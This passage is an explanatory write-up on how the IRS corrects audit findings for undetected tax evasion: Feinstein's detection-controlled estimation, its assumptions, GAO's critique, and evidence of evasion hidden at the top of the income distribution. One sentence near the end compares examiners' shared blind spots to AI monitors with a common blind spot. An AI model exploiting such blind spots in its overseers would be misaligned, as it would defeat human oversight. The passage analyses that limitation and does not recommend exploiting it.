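| 1985 | 1.96 | 1.47 to 2.45 | 1.15 to 2.77 |

Elsewhere, he gives the range as roughly 1.60 to 2.4, which favors the first reading. Under the second reading, the examiners could have found between 36% and 87% of the evasion in 1985.

Feinstein applied the multipliers to the audit findings and estimated a total tax gap of $63.4 billion for 1982 and $83.7 billion for 1987. The IRS's own estimates were $62.6 billion and $84.9 billion. The IRS had used multipliers that varied by kind of income, from 1.0 to 3.28, and most of them came from its 1976 comparison with third-party documents. Feinstein argued that the agreement should substantially increase confidence in both sets of estimates, because the methods rest on very different principles.

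Feinstein's agreement with the IRS is real evidence, but it is easy to overrate. He re-estimated only the tax gap from individuals who filed returns and took the figures for corporations and nonfilers from the IRS. For filers in 1982, he got $47 billion and the IRS got $46.2 billion. (For 1987, his table prints $84.6 billion for filers, which must be a mistake because it is more than the total. The other rows imply $65.8 billion, and the IRS had $67 billion.) Both methods also start from what TCMP examiners found, so they can disagree only about the size of the correction for what examiners missed. Feinstein gives a 90% interval of ±$9.5 billion for the 1987 total, so coming within $1.2 billion of the IRS figure was partly luck.

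### Results that don't fit

Feinstein split evasion into hidden income and overstated deductions and estimated a separate detection rate for each. He estimated that examiners found a somewhat smaller share of the overstated deductions than of the hidden income. This contradicts what tax examiners generally believe. People who claim a deduction are expected to have receipts, so false deductions should be easier to find than unrecorded income. Feinstein called the results "somewhat troubling", and they are one reason he is cautious about the absolute level of detection.

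He also calculated multipliers that don't rely on this result. These assume that examiners find every overstated deduction, and correct only hidden income:

| What the multiplier covers | 1982 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| All evasion, from the main model | 1.94 | 1.96 |
| Hidden income only | 2.38 | 3.03 |
| All evasion, if examiners find every false deduction | 2.01 | 2.77 |

For 1982, the change makes little difference. For 1985, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.77, and the share of evasion that examiners found falls from 51% to 36%. If the filers' part of the 1987 gap rose in proportion, the total would be about $111 billion, about a third more than Feinstein's published estimate. Feinstein noted that three of his four overall multipliers were close to 2, and he considered the two from the main model the most reliable. Still, the fourth shows that replacing one plausible assumption with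 another can change the estimate substantially.

The model also estimated that examiners found a larger share of evasion on returns with more forms attached, although one would expect the opposite. Examiners may try harder on complicated returns. People with complicated returns may also hide more, and the model may have wrongly attributed this to better detection because the number of forms appears only in the detection equation. Feinstein could not test which explanation was right because the data do not easily separate the two effects.

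The evasion equation fitted poorly as well. The estimated spread σ₁ for 1982 was about $7,450, although examiners had found only about $1,000 per return on average, and the 1985 estimate was even higher. This is probably because a few people hide very large amounts. A bell curve has thin tails, so it can account for these people only if it is very wide, and it then describes everyone else badly. Feinstein suggested using a lopsided distribution such as the log-normal, or treating filers as a mixture of two populations.

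This affects the multiplier directly, because the model uses the distribution of hidden amounts to estimate how much income was hidden for each amount found. If the assumed distribution is wrong, the estimate of what examiners miss will be wrong too. In the simplified example above, 2% of filers hid $5,000. If the true figure is 4%, a $1,000 finding implies about $2,200 of hidden income instead of $1,900, even though the examiner's ability is the same.

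### What if examiners flag honest people?

All of these estimates assume that examiners never report evasion that didn't happen. Feinstein wrote that this assumption matched IRS "folklore" and that it would be interesting to check how much it affected his results.

The assumption matters because DCE takes every extra finding as a sign of skill. Go back to examiner A, who flagged 300 returns out of 1,000, and examiner B, who flagged 150. Suppose that only 20% of the returns contain a violation, and that both examiners sometimes get it wrong:

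| | Violations found, out of 200 | Clean returns flagged, out of 800 | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Examiner B | 120 | 30 | 150 |

The flags are the same as before, but the conclusions from them are now wrong. The true rate is 20%, below the supposed minimum of 30%. The examiners flagged 450 returns but there were only 400 violations, so the correct multiplier for the pooled flags is below one. B's detection rate is two-thirds of A's, not half. DCE would treat A as the better examiner to imitate, when A is just quicker to accuse people.

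Examiners have many chances to make such mistakes because some tax rules are ambiguous. A strict examiner will disallow a deduction that a lenient one would accept. Romanov (2003), in *Costs and Benefits of Marginal Reallocation of Tax Agency Resources*, quotes Feinstein's 1990 paper as saying that these "gray areas" may be a bigger problem in practice than outright false detection. The effect on the two-examiner comparison is the same, since a difference in how examiners read the law looks like a difference in how well they find evasion.

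Romanov, an economist at the Bank of Israel, thought the assumption was too restrictive. In Israel, self-employed people who dispute an audit can ask for another one, usually by a different inspector. Between 6% and 15% of audits went to this second stage, depending on the type of taxpayer, and Romanov writes that many of these led to a significant correction of the original assessment. This suggests that some findings were false, but it doesn't measure how many. A second inspector may lower an assessment to settle a dispute, and some wrongly assessed people won't complain because a second audit would cost them more than the tax.

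Romanov therefore extended Feinstein's model to allow errors in both directions. In his version, detection happens in two steps:

1. The inspector either gets the hidden amount exactly right or doesn't. The probability depends on things like the complexity of the case and the inspector's experience and workload.
2. If the inspector gets it wrong, a separate equation determines the amount that the inspector reports. It can be higher or lower than the true amount.

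An inspector's finding of $1,000 can then mean that the taxpayer hid exactly that amount, hid more and the inspector missed some, or hid less, possibly nothing, and the inspector overstated it. The model calculates the likelihood of the finding by adding up the probabilities of all these cases, so it no longer has to assume that the inspector who finds the most is the best.

The extra flexibility makes the model harder to estimate, because it has three equations to estimate from the same audit results. With the bell-curve assumptions, Romanov relies on the mathematical shape of the equations to tell them apart. Relaxing those assumptions requires, for each equation, at least one variable that affects it and neither of the others. An inspector's workload, for example, might affect how often the inspector makes mistakes without affecting how much people evade.

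The model also assumes that inspectors are impartial and don't lean toward either kind of error. Romanov acknowledged that an inspector acts as both prosecutor and judge, which usually favors the agency.

His printed likelihood formula also appears to have a mistake. It multiplies every erroneous finding by the probability that the taxpayer evaded, which leaves out honest taxpayers whom an inspector wrongly flags. Anyone using the model would need to add that case. Romanov did not fit the model to his Israeli data, so he does not estimate how often inspectors flag honest people or how much the multiplier would fall if they do.

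## How much does the correction change the official tax gap?

For tax years 2014 to 2016, the errors and evasion that examiners found in the IRS's random audits imply that individuals underreported $145 billion of income tax a year. The IRS's published estimate was $278 billion. The extra $133 billion is mostly tax on income that the examiners missed, which the IRS estimates with DCE. With the correction, people who filed on time underreported 17% of the individual income tax they owed, compared with about 10% without it.

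The correction applies to only part of the tax gap. GAO notes that the IRS doesn't use DCE for people who file no return, or for those who report their tax correctly but don't pay it on time. For small corporations, the IRS starts from operational audits and mainly adjusts for how it chose them.

DCE raises the estimate for self-employment tax, the Social Security and Medicare contributions that business owners pay for themselves, because they owe it on the same hidden income. The IRS put that gap at $53 billion a year. Business owners can deduct half of this tax from their income, and the correction multiplies the estimated error in that deduction by 2.6. If the correction raises the self-employment tax gap by the same factor, about $33 billion of the $53 billion is also undetected. Adding the $133 billion brings the undetected amount to about a third of the total tax gap of $496 billion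 a year. GAO's report at one point describes the adjustment as half of the tax gap, but it is half of only individual income tax underreporting.

### From four multipliers to separate estimates

Feinstein's model estimated evasion for a whole return, and the IRS also wanted to know which kinds of income people were hiding. It hired Feinstein and Brian Erard, an economic consultant, to extend the method. The IRS first used the results in its estimates for tax year 2001, in the form of four multipliers, which Risler and colleagues list:

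| Kind of income | Simple returns: no business income, total income under $100,000 | Business returns, and total income of $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| High visibility (wages, interest, pensions, capital gains) | 2.009 | 2.340 |
| Low visibility (business, farm, partnership and rental income) | 4.158 | 3.348 |

Total income here means income before subtracting losses. If an examiner found that a plumber had left out $1,000 of interest and $1,000 of business income, the IRS estimated the plumber's true unreported income as $2,340 + $3,348 = $5,688. The multipliers imply that examiners found between 24% and 50% of unreported income, depending on the category. Detection is lowest for low-visibility income on simple returns, perhaps because examiners don't expect much of it there.

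The IRS applied these multipliers only to increases in income that examiners found in face-to-face audits. A multiplier can't add hidden income to a return on which the examiner found none, so the method assigned all the undetected income to people examiners had already caught. That may give a reasonable national total, but it gives a poor picture of who is hiding income.

For tax year 2006, the IRS replaced the four multipliers with estimates for more detailed kinds of income. It did not yet have enough new audits to re-estimate detection rates, so it carried over the estimates from the 2001 audits. This assumes that examiners were, on average, as good at finding income in the 2006 audits as in the 2001 ones. Suppose people hid $100 million in each year, and examiners found 50% of it in the first year and 60% in the second. Multiplying the $60 million they found in the second year by the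 old multiplier of 2 gives $120 million, so estimated evasion would rise by 20% even though actual evasion had not changed.

Estimates for later years relied on more recent audits:

| Tax years of the estimate | Tax years of the audits used to estimate detection | Individual underreporting per year | Share of tax underreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2001 | $235 billion | 19% |
| 2008–2010 | 2006–2008 | $264 billion | 22% |
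| 2011–2013 | 2008–2013 (2006–2013 for business and farm income) | $245 billion | 18% |
| 2014–2016 | 2011–2015 | $278 billion | 17% |

The IRS still had to carry over some detection estimates for 2008–2010 because the 2009 and 2010 audits were not ready in time. It matched old and new returns more carefully than before, using factors such as whether a return differed from third-party documents and whether the examiner had found anything. For 2011–2013, it could estimate undetected income directly on the returns it was measuring.

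The IRS changed its method at the same time as the drop from 22% to 18%, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that people became more honest. GAO reports that the correction was proportionally larger in at least one earlier round than in 2014–2016. IRS officials told GAO that the tax gap estimate isn't suitable for judging the agency's performance, because compliance also depends on factors such as taxpayers' behavior and the complexity of the law.

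### How the current version works

The IRS now splits Feinstein's single evasion equation into two for each kind of income. One predicts the chance that a filer misreported that income, and the other predicts the amount misreported by those who did. The model can therefore represent a group in which many people leave out small sums, such as people with occasional gig work.

A detection equation then estimates how much of the unreported income examiners find. It accounts for the examiner's experience and whether the examiner is an office-based tax compliance officer or a revenue agent. As in Feinstein's study, it also includes an individual effect for each examiner who audited enough returns with the kind of income in question, typically 15 or more.

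Even with several years of audits, the IRS doesn't have enough data to estimate a separate detection equation for every line on the tax return. Sole proprietor income and farm income each have their own equation. Capital gains, rents, partnership income and a few other items that examiners routinely check share one. Wages, interest, pensions and other well-documented items share another. For the well-documented items, the model also accounts for whether IRS staff marked the item for examination and whether the return disagreed with third-party documents.

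The 15-audit requirement will be harder to meet now that the IRS has cut its samples, because fewer examiners will have 15 returns with, say, farm income. IRS officials told GAO that they may have to add older random audits or operational audits. Using older audits would again require assuming that detection rates stay the same, and using operational audits would bring back selection error.

The fitted model gives most returns some chance of undetected income, although the chance is usually very small where the examiner found nothing. The IRS could multiply each return's chance by the predicted amount and add the result to the return. But then nearly every taxpayer in the country would have a little hidden income of every kind. To avoid this, the IRS assigns undetected income at random, separately for each kind of income:

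1. Calculate the chance that the return has undetected income, given whether the examiner found any.
2. Calculate how much the filer would have hidden in total if there is undetected income.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is no larger than the chance from step 1, assign the total from step 2 to the return. Otherwise, keep only what the examiner found.
5. Add up the weighted amounts to get an estimate for the whole population.

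Suppose 1,000 similar returns each have a 3% chance of containing $10,000 of undetected income. Spreading the income evenly would add $300 to every return. The random draw adds $10,000 to about 30 returns and nothing to the rest. The expected total is $300,000 either way, but the tax owed can differ, because an extra $10,000 is much more likely than an extra $300 to push a family into a higher tax bracket or disqualify it from a credit.

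Another draw might pick 25 returns or 36, so the IRS repeats steps 3 to 5 ten times, calculates the tax gap in each of the ten simulated data sets, and averages the results. All ten sets use the same predicted chances and amounts, so they differ only because of the random draws. The differences don't measure how far off the estimate would be if the detection equation were wrong.

Tip income needed a separate assumption. Customers often pay tips in cash, and tips are concentrated in a few occupations, so the random audits contain too few cases to estimate how much tip income examiners miss. The IRS instead assumed that people misreport tips at the same rate that examiners had found for sole proprietors' net income. Part of the correction to wages therefore comes from this assumption rather than from comparing examiners.

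### What the correction does to each kind of income

Risler and colleagues compare the tax gap based on examiners' findings with the final estimate. They call the ratio between the two an implicit multiplier, because the IRS no longer uses multipliers in the calculation.

| Source of the tax gap, 2014–2016 | Found by examiners | After the correction | Implicit multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole proprietors | $34 billion | $80 billion | 2.3 |
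| Partnerships, S corporations, estates and trusts | $6 billion | $25 billion | 4.2 |
| Rents and royalties | $6 billion | $21 billion | 3.3 |
| Capital gains | $4 billion | $18 billion | 4.5 |
| Wages, salaries and tips | $3 billion | $7 billion | 2.7 |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | $24 billion | $28 billion | 1.2 |
| Child tax credits | $8 billion | $8 billion | 0.9 |
| All individual underreporting | $145 billion | $278 billion | 1.9 |

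(S corporations, like partnerships, generally pay no income tax themselves and pass their profits on to their owners, who report them on their own returns.)

The correction changes how much each group appears to contribute to the tax gap. Examiners found a gap from the EITC four times as large as the gap from partnerships, S corporations, estates and trusts, but after the correction the two are nearly equal. Tax credits' share of individual underreporting falls from 27% to 15%. Anyone who uses the corrected figures to decide whom the IRS should audit is relying heavily on the detection model.

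The implicit multiplier is higher for income with some third-party information, such as capital gains and partnership income (4.3), than for income with little or none, such as sole proprietors' profits (2.5). Examiners probably find it easier to compare a plumber's bank deposits with reported sales than to trace a partner's share of profit back through a complicated business.

These multipliers compare amounts of tax, and multipliers for income can differ. Suppose a shop owner reports a loss of $10,000 when the true result is a profit of $10,000, and the examiner finds half of the missing $20,000. That brings the owner's income to zero, so no income tax is due. Correcting for the undetected half doubles the unreported income, but it may raise the unreported tax from zero to a positive amount. Tax rates that rise with income have a similar effect. For long-term capital gains, for example,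 the implicit multiplier is 2.9 for income and 4.8 for tax.

An implicit multiplier can also fall below one, even though the IRS only adds undetected income. A sole proprietor who hides $10,000 of profit typically fails to pay about $1,400 in self-employment tax, but also fails to claim a deduction for half of that, about $700. When the IRS adds the hidden profit, it also has to add the missed deduction. Across all taxpayers, these missed deductions offset some of the overstated ones, so the net error in deductions, exemptions and similar items after the correction is 0.9 times what examiners found.

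The child tax credits have a multiplier of 0.9 for a related reason. Part of a credit may be nonrefundable, which means it can reduce a tax bill to zero but no further. A family with little tax to pay may be unable to use all of it. If the family had more income than it reported, it owed more tax and could have used more of the credit, so it overclaimed by less than the examiner thought.

A multiplier of exactly one doesn't necessarily mean that examiners found everything. For education credits, it is one because the IRS's software doesn't recalculate those credits when income changes. For alimony, the IRS had too few cases to estimate undetected income, so it added none.

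The IRS also uses DCE only for income, so it doesn't add back false deductions that examiners miss. The correction raises the gap from deductions only from $20 billion to $22 billion, presumably because an overstated deduction saves more tax for someone who turns out to have a higher income. If examiners miss half of the false deductions, which Feinstein's puzzling result makes conceivable, the gap from deductions is about twice as large as the IRS estimates.

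### The 2024 GAO review

GAO's main criticism was that the IRS added $133 billion to its estimate without studying why examiners miss so much income. The research staff who produce the estimate didn't tell the audit divisions where DCE suggested that examiners were missing income. Officials in the division whose examiners carry out the random audits were unfamiliar with DCE. GAO suggested checking whether missed income is related to examiners' experience or pay grade, and whether the patterns are consistent over time and across kinds of income. Consistent patterns would give outsiders more reason to trust the correction, and the IRS could use them to train examiners.

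Some of the congressional staff and outside advisers whom GAO interviewed doubted the correction's accuracy. Several cited a 2022 Tax Policy Center paper by Daniel Hemel, Janet Holtzblatt and Steve Rosenthal that gives reasons why DCE might overestimate or underestimate evasion. IRS officials acknowledged that they don't know which it does, but described the method as reasonable and the best currently available.

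The IRS also doesn't publish standard errors or any other measure of uncertainty for the tax gap. It told GAO that it estimates different parts of the gap by different methods, whose errors are difficult to combine. This doesn't explain why there is no margin of error for individual underreporting alone. Feinstein's multiplier for 1982 had a margin of about ±0.42 on the narrower reading of his results. If the IRS's overall multiplier of 1.9 had the same margin, individual underreporting could be between about $215 billion and $340 billion. The IRS uses more audits and a different model, so its real margin could be larger or smaller.

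Examiners are also sometimes wrong. Taxpayers can dispute an examiner's findings within the IRS or in court, and some win. The tax gap estimate starts from what examiners recommended, so it can include amounts that taxpayers never owed. DCE then multiplies the error. If 10% of the $145 billion were wrong, removing it would lower the final estimate by about $28 billion, assuming the multiplier stayed at 1.9.

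The multiplier could also be too high. IRS officials told GAO that if some examiners wrongly find noncompliance, DCE may raise other examiners' results to match. Romanov tried to solve this problem. Reversal rates would be only a rough guide to the size of the problem, since some reversals are settlements.

The IRS agreed with GAO's recommendations. In a letter of April 17, 2024, reproduced in the GAO report, it wrote that its research office was already working with the audit divisions to study the causes of undetected noncompliance. The IRS set a deadline of March 15, 2025.

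Staff losses may have slowed this work. GAO had found that fewer than 10 people prepared the tax gap estimates, alongside other duties. Their division has since lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*, and three of its directors resigned in May 2025. The article doesn't report how many of those who left worked on the tax gap.

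### Projections after 2016

The IRS's projections for later years mostly assume that compliance stayed at its 2014–2016 level, so they also carry forward the correction for undetected income. If that correction has grown in line with total underreporting, it accounts for about $180 billion of the $696 billion gap projected for 2022, not counting self-employment tax.

The projections can change without any new evidence about compliance. In 2023, the IRS projected a gap of $688 billion for tax year 2021. It later raised the figure to $708 billion, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. The projection for 2022 is $696 billion, but the $12 billion drop is not evidence that compliance improved, because the method largely assumes that it stayed the same. After late payments and enforcement, the IRS expected a net gap of $606 billion for 2022.

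GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates the tax lost to fraud, a narrower quantity than the tax gap, at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, based on data from 2018 to 2024. One of GAO's three simulations covers detected and undetected potential fraud within the tax gap. The others start from fraud that the IRS has detected or that has gone through the courts, and from evasion in the shadow economy. Unlike GAO, which gives a range, the IRS publishes the tax gap as a single number. According to Reilly, in *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds*, the IRS's chief executive, Bisignano, objected that GAO's definition of fraud was too broad and included behavior that more common kinds of noncompliance could explain.

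## What if every examiner misses the same thing?

For tax years 2008 to 2013, DCE estimated nearly three times as much unreported income as examiners had found. The size of that correction depends on an estimate of how much the average examiner misses. Comparing two examiners who audit similar returns shows how much more one finds than the other, but not how much they both miss. If no examiner ever finds a certain kind of evasion, it creates no differences between examiners, so a method that relies on those differences cannot detect it.

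### Where the absolute level comes from

Feinstein illustrated the problem with an example in which both evasion and detection follow exponential formulas:

chance that a filer evades = p₀ × e^(x₁β₁)

chance that an examiner catches an evader = q₀ × e^(x₂β₂)

Here p₀ is the average violation rate and q₀ is the average detection rate. The exponential terms raise or lower these rates depending on the filer's and the examiner's characteristics. The audit results show only how often an examiner finds a violation, which is the product of the two formulas. That product contains p₀ × q₀, and the data can't separate p₀ from q₀.

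Suppose business owners are 1.5 times as likely to evade as the average filer and wage earners 0.5 times as likely. Strong examiners have 1.2 times the average detection rate, and weak ones 0.8 times. Compare a country where 20% of filers evade and examiners catch 60% of them with one where 60% evade and examiners catch 20%:

| Filer and examiner | 20% evade, 60% caught | 60% evade, 20% caught | Share of returns flagged in both |
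|---|---|---|---|
| Wage earner, weak examiner | 10% × 48% | 30% × 16% | 4.8% |
| Wage earner, strong examiner | 10% × 72% | 30% × 24% | 7.2% |
| Business owner, weak examiner | 30% × 48% | 90% × 16% | 14.4% |
| Business owner, strong examiner | 30% × 72% | 90% × 24% | 21.6% |

The two countries produce identical audit results, although the correct multiplier is 1.67 in one and 5 in the other. The results still show that business owners evade three times as often as wage earners, and that strong examiners catch 50% more evaders than weak ones. This is why Feinstein trusted his comparisons more than his estimates of absolute levels.

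He had shown in 1990 that this pair of exponential formulas is the only one for which the levels formally can't be separated. Any other standard formula yields an estimate of the average detection rate, but it relies on the assumed shape of the curve to separate the levels.

For example, suppose examiners flag 10% of filers with no side business, 20% of those with one and 26.7% of those with two. A common assumption, the logistic curve, is that each extra side business multiplies the odds of evading by the same factor. (The odds are the chance of evading divided by the chance of not evading.)

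| Assumed detection rate | Evaders with no, one and two side businesses | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10%, 20%, 27% | 2.3, then 1.5 |
| 60% | 17%, 33%, 44% | 2.5, then 1.6 |
| 30% | 33%, 67%, 89% | 4, then 4 |

All three rows match the flags perfectly, but only the last satisfies the logistic assumption, so the computer would report a detection rate of 30%. Under that assumption, the small increase from 20% to 26.7% implies that nearly everyone in the third group already evades. But a second side business may not make people much more likely to evade. In that case, the detection rate could be 60% or 100%, and no number of extra audits would correct the estimate. Feinstein's models use the cumulative bell curve instead of the logistic curve, but it also levels off near 100%.

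### The best examiners set the standard

Feinstein described the same problem more intuitively. In effect, DCE identifies the best examiners in the data, assigns them the highest detection rates, and rates everyone else relative to them. Across his models, the best examiners' estimated detection rate varied from about 75% to over 90%.

That variation matters because everything else scales with it. Suppose the average examiner finds 60% as much as the best ones, and examiners have found $100 million:

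| Detection rate of the best examiners | Detection rate of the average examiner | Estimated total evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | $167 million |
| 90% | 54% | $185 million |
| 75% | 45% | $222 million |
| 50% | 30% | $333 million |

Lowering the assumed detection rate from 90% to 75%, within Feinstein's own range, raises the estimated total by a fifth. The last row shows the total if even the best examiners missed half of the violations.

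After discussions with IRS researchers, Feinstein suggested that the IRS identify a few outstanding examiners by some other means and give them a set of reference cases. Suppose they audit 500 randomly chosen returns and find evasion on 45%, while ordinary examiners find it on 30% of similar returns. If the outstanding examiners find every evader, ordinary examiners find 67% of them, and this estimate no longer depends on the shape of a curve.

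But this replaces one assumption with another. If the outstanding examiners catch only 80% of evaders, the true violation rate is 56%, and ordinary examiners catch 53% of evaders. Reference cases let the IRS compare ordinary examiners with outstanding ones, so it would still need other evidence on what the outstanding ones miss.

The first NRP study included a calibration sample. Feinstein wrote in 2004 that the IRS audited all of the roughly 1,100 returns in it, and that staff marked issues for examination more aggressively than usual. The IRS also recorded how it would otherwise have handled each return, including whether it would have accepted the return without contacting the taxpayer. Researchers could therefore estimate how much evasion the program's shortcuts missed.

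This sample did not provide the reference cases Feinstein had proposed in 1991. His 2004 plan did not give the returns to outstanding examiners, and he warned that there might not be enough cases per examiner to estimate detection. At 15 returns each, 1,100 returns would cover at most 73 examiners. He also noted that researchers would have learned more if the same returns had been audited twice, first in the usual way and then as part of the calibration sample. The IRS did not do this because of the burden on taxpayers.

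### What later enforcement exposed

In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2023) checked the random audits against evasion found in other ways. Two of the five researchers work at the IRS. They used 105,167 random audits for tax years 2006 to 2013, including 12,003 of people in the top 1% by reported income.

Examiners in these audits found that people had failed to report 4.0% of their true income, meaning reported income plus whatever the examiners found. The rate was about 4% to 5% for most income groups but only 0.6% for the top 0.01%. Either the richest Americans hide a smaller share of their income, or examiners miss more of what they hide.

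Operational audits provide a simple test because they give a minimum for the whole group's evasion. From 2007 to 2013, operational audits of the top 0.01% by reported income led the IRS to assess an average of $967 million a year in additional tax. Even if everyone the IRS did not audit was honest, the group evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed. The random audits, projected onto the whole group, implied less than 0.05%. The difference could be due to chance, because the random sample contains few people this rich. But the IRS audited only about 17% of the group each year, so total evasion was presumably well above the minimum. Guyton and colleagues calculate that if operational audits uncovered even half of the group's evasion, the random audits would almost certainly have produced a higher figure than they did.

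In 2008, the US government began a crackdown on hidden foreign accounts. Many people came forward through a voluntary disclosure program under threat of prosecution. Others quietly began filing the report that Americans with more than $10,000 abroad must submit. Guyton and colleagues looked at the tax returns of 50,020 people in the disclosure program and 31,752 people who first reported an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011. The second group disclosed $124 billion.

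Some of these people had been randomly audited before they came forward. Examiners had specifically checked whether the taxpayer should have reported a foreign account in 41 cases from the second group and 98 cases from the disclosure program. They flagged fewer than five in each group, so the detection rate was below 10% in the second group and at most about 4% among program participants.

The researchers recognized that these rates are probably too low. Someone whose hidden account came up in a random audit would have had no reason to come forward later, so the lists consist mostly of people the examiners had missed. Another comparison largely avoids this problem. Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appear on the lists, which cover only some offshore evaders, while the random audits implied a far smaller share. A few people on the lists may have had legitimate accounts and not known about the reporting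 rule, but that is unlikely to explain the difference.

When the IRS randomly audits an owner of a pass-through business (a partnership or S corporation), the examiner checks whether the owner reported the profit shown on a statement from the business, but usually not whether the business calculated that profit correctly. The highest earners receive about 45% of their reported income through such businesses, compared with less than 5% for the bottom 90%.

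Examiners found that about 60% of sole proprietors and 14.5% of pass-through owners had underreported their business income. They found pass-through underreporting by auditing the business itself in only 3.8% of cases, but those cases accounted for 58% of the dollar value of the pass-through underreporting they found.

A separate program gives an idea of what the IRS's ordinary random audits of individuals missed. For 2003 and 2004, the IRS randomly audited 4,515 S corporations and found that they had underreported 19.5% of their net income. The audits of individuals had found underreporting of 4.6% for partnership and S corporation income combined.

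The S corporation audits may have missed some evasion too. Examiners found that large companies owned by people in the top 0.1% failed to report only about 5% of their income. Yet when the IRS later ordered participants in certain tax schemes to identify themselves, very high-income owners of large S corporations were especially likely to be among them. In one such scheme, disclosed by 12,874 S corporation owners, a business pays premiums to an offshore insurance company that its owner also controls, and deducts them as an expense. If the insurance isn't genuine, this is evasion. The disclosures don't show how much large companies underreport, but they are a reason to doubt the 5% figure.

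### Why the hardest evasion to find is concentrated at the top

Guyton and colleagues explain this pattern by adding one choice to the standard economic model of tax evasion. A taxpayer can pay a fixed cost, such as fees for lawyers and a shell company, to reduce the chance that an examiner finds the evasion. The chance of getting caught is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the examiner finds the evasion.

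Suppose concealment costs $50,000 and the tax rate is 35%. Someone hiding $100,000 would save at most $35,000 in tax, less than the concealment costs. Someone hiding $5 million could save $1.75 million, far more than the cost. In the model, concealment is worth the cost above some level of income, as long as rich people still want to evade tax on a meaningful share of their income. The model doesn't rule out concealment at lower incomes, and the researchers note that self-employed people at all income levels hide cash sales.

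Evaders choose how to evade partly according to what examiners can find, which is a problem for any estimation method that learns from detected cases. In the model, more frequent ordinary audits make people more likely to want concealment, because the audits raise the risk only for those who haven't paid for it. An agency could therefore audit more people, find less evasion per audit, and wrongly conclude that people had become more honest.

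### Evasion by income group after the correction

Guyton and colleagues used outside evidence to estimate each type of unreported income that the random audits missed. For offshore income, they started with an estimate that US households held $1,058 billion in tax havens in 2007. They assumed that 95% of it was hidden and that it earned a taxable return of 6%, which gives $60.3 billion of unreported income. With less and more extreme assumptions, the figure ranges from $28.7 billion to $165 billion. It depends most on the rate of return, for which there is little direct evidence.

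For pass-through businesses, they assumed that 20% of business income was missing, based mainly on the S corporation audits, and that this missing income was distributed like reported pass-through income. They also removed the part of the official correction that might already cover this evasion, to avoid counting it twice.

These additions raise total unreported income only from 10.7% of true income, after the DCE correction, to 12.1%. They have a much larger effect on the top 1%, whose unreported income rises by half:

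| Income group, ranked by estimated true income | Found by examiners | With DCE | With DCE, offshore and pass-through evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 90% | 61% | 48% | 43% |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 28% | 28% | 27% |
| Top 1% | 11% | 24% | 31% |
| Top 0.01% (included in the top 1%) | 0.6% | 5% | 7.5% |

Each column shows how unreported income is divided between the groups. Examiners found that the top 1% failed to report 2.3% of its own true income. After all the corrections, the figure is about 16% for the top 1% and about 10% for the bottom 90%.

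Part of the increase for the top 1% comes from an assumption about how to distribute the income that DCE adds. The model estimates how much income examiners missed, but it doesn't reliably identify who earned it. Guyton and colleagues distributed each kind of undetected income in the same way as that kind of income after audit. When they used other methods, the top 1%'s share of all unreported income ranged from 22% to 40%, even though the national total from DCE was the same.

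### What DCE estimates

Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on “Income Inequality in the United States”*, break unreported income down as follows:

unreported income = found by examiners + added by DCE + undetectable + error

Undetectable income is income that even the best examiners can't find with the information and procedures they have. Examiners without information from foreign banks could not find most hidden accounts. Examiners who weren't supposed to open a large partnership's books would not find false expenses in them.

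DCE therefore estimates what examiners would find if they all matched the best ones, using the same information and following the same rules. Guyton and colleagues say the IRS's current version assumes that some examiners find everything, which they consider too strong an assumption. A group of AI monitors with a shared blind spot would have the same problem.

So the corrected total depends partly on how the IRS conducts audits. If it told examiners to check every pass-through business, they would find more violations, and the DCE estimate would probably rise even if taxpayers behaved the same. The IRS probably misses less offshore income now than in the years studied, because foreign banks began reporting Americans' accounts to it in 2014. It may miss more pass-through income, because its audit rate for these businesses fell by more than 80% between 2011 and 2019, to about 0.05%.

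The DCE total isn't a guaranteed minimum for true evasion either, because wrong findings push the estimate up while evasion that nobody can find pulls it down. Evidence from offshore accounts and pass-through businesses suggests that the estimate is too low at the top of the income distribution. There is less evidence about everyone else. No crackdown has exposed a large sample of people who hide cash, so nobody has been able to run the same test on them. Iselin and Reck concede that DCE may miss some undetected income among the bottom 99%, but doubt that it misses enough there to offset what it misses at the top.

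### The dispute over who has the missing income

Official US statistics on national income include an estimate of unreported income, much of it based on DCE. Anyone who uses these statistics to measure inequality has to decide who earned the unreported income. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the top 1%'s share of income before tax has risen sharply since the 1960s. Gerald Auten and David Splinter estimate a much smaller rise, of 3.0 percentage points from 1962 to 2014. The two estimates differ by 4.6 points, of which 1.6 come from the treatment of unreported income. Splinter called this the most consequential difference between the two approaches, and said that his own agrees with special audit studies (*David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman*, Marginal Revolution, 2020).

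Piketty, Saez and Zucman assume that people hide income in proportion to what they report, so they assign twice as much hidden partnership income to someone who reports twice as much partnership income. Auten and Splinter assume that undetected income is distributed like the income that examiners found. The choice matters because examiners missed roughly two-thirds of unreported income, and the top 1% had about 20% of reported income in 2006 to 2013 but only 11% of the unreported income that examiners found.

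Iselin and Reck estimated how each assumption changes the growth in the top 1%'s share from 1962 to 2014, compared with using reported income alone:

| How unreported income is distributed | Effect on growth in the top 1%'s share |
|---|---|
| Like the income examiners found (Auten and Splinter) | −0.46 points |
| Like reported income of the same kind, by income group (Iselin and Reck) | +0.52 points |
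| In proportion to each person's positive reported income (Piketty, Saez and Zucman) | +1.12 points |

The third method gives a larger increase than the second because of re-ranking. People who report high incomes receive more hidden income and move further up, while people who report business losses receive none. But someone who reports a loss of $200,000 and hides $1 million of profit belongs near the top. In a reply printed in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter objected that his opponents assign about 50% of underreported business income to the top 1% by reported income. He cited a study by Andrew Johns and Joel Slemrod in which this group accounted for only 5% of underreporting.

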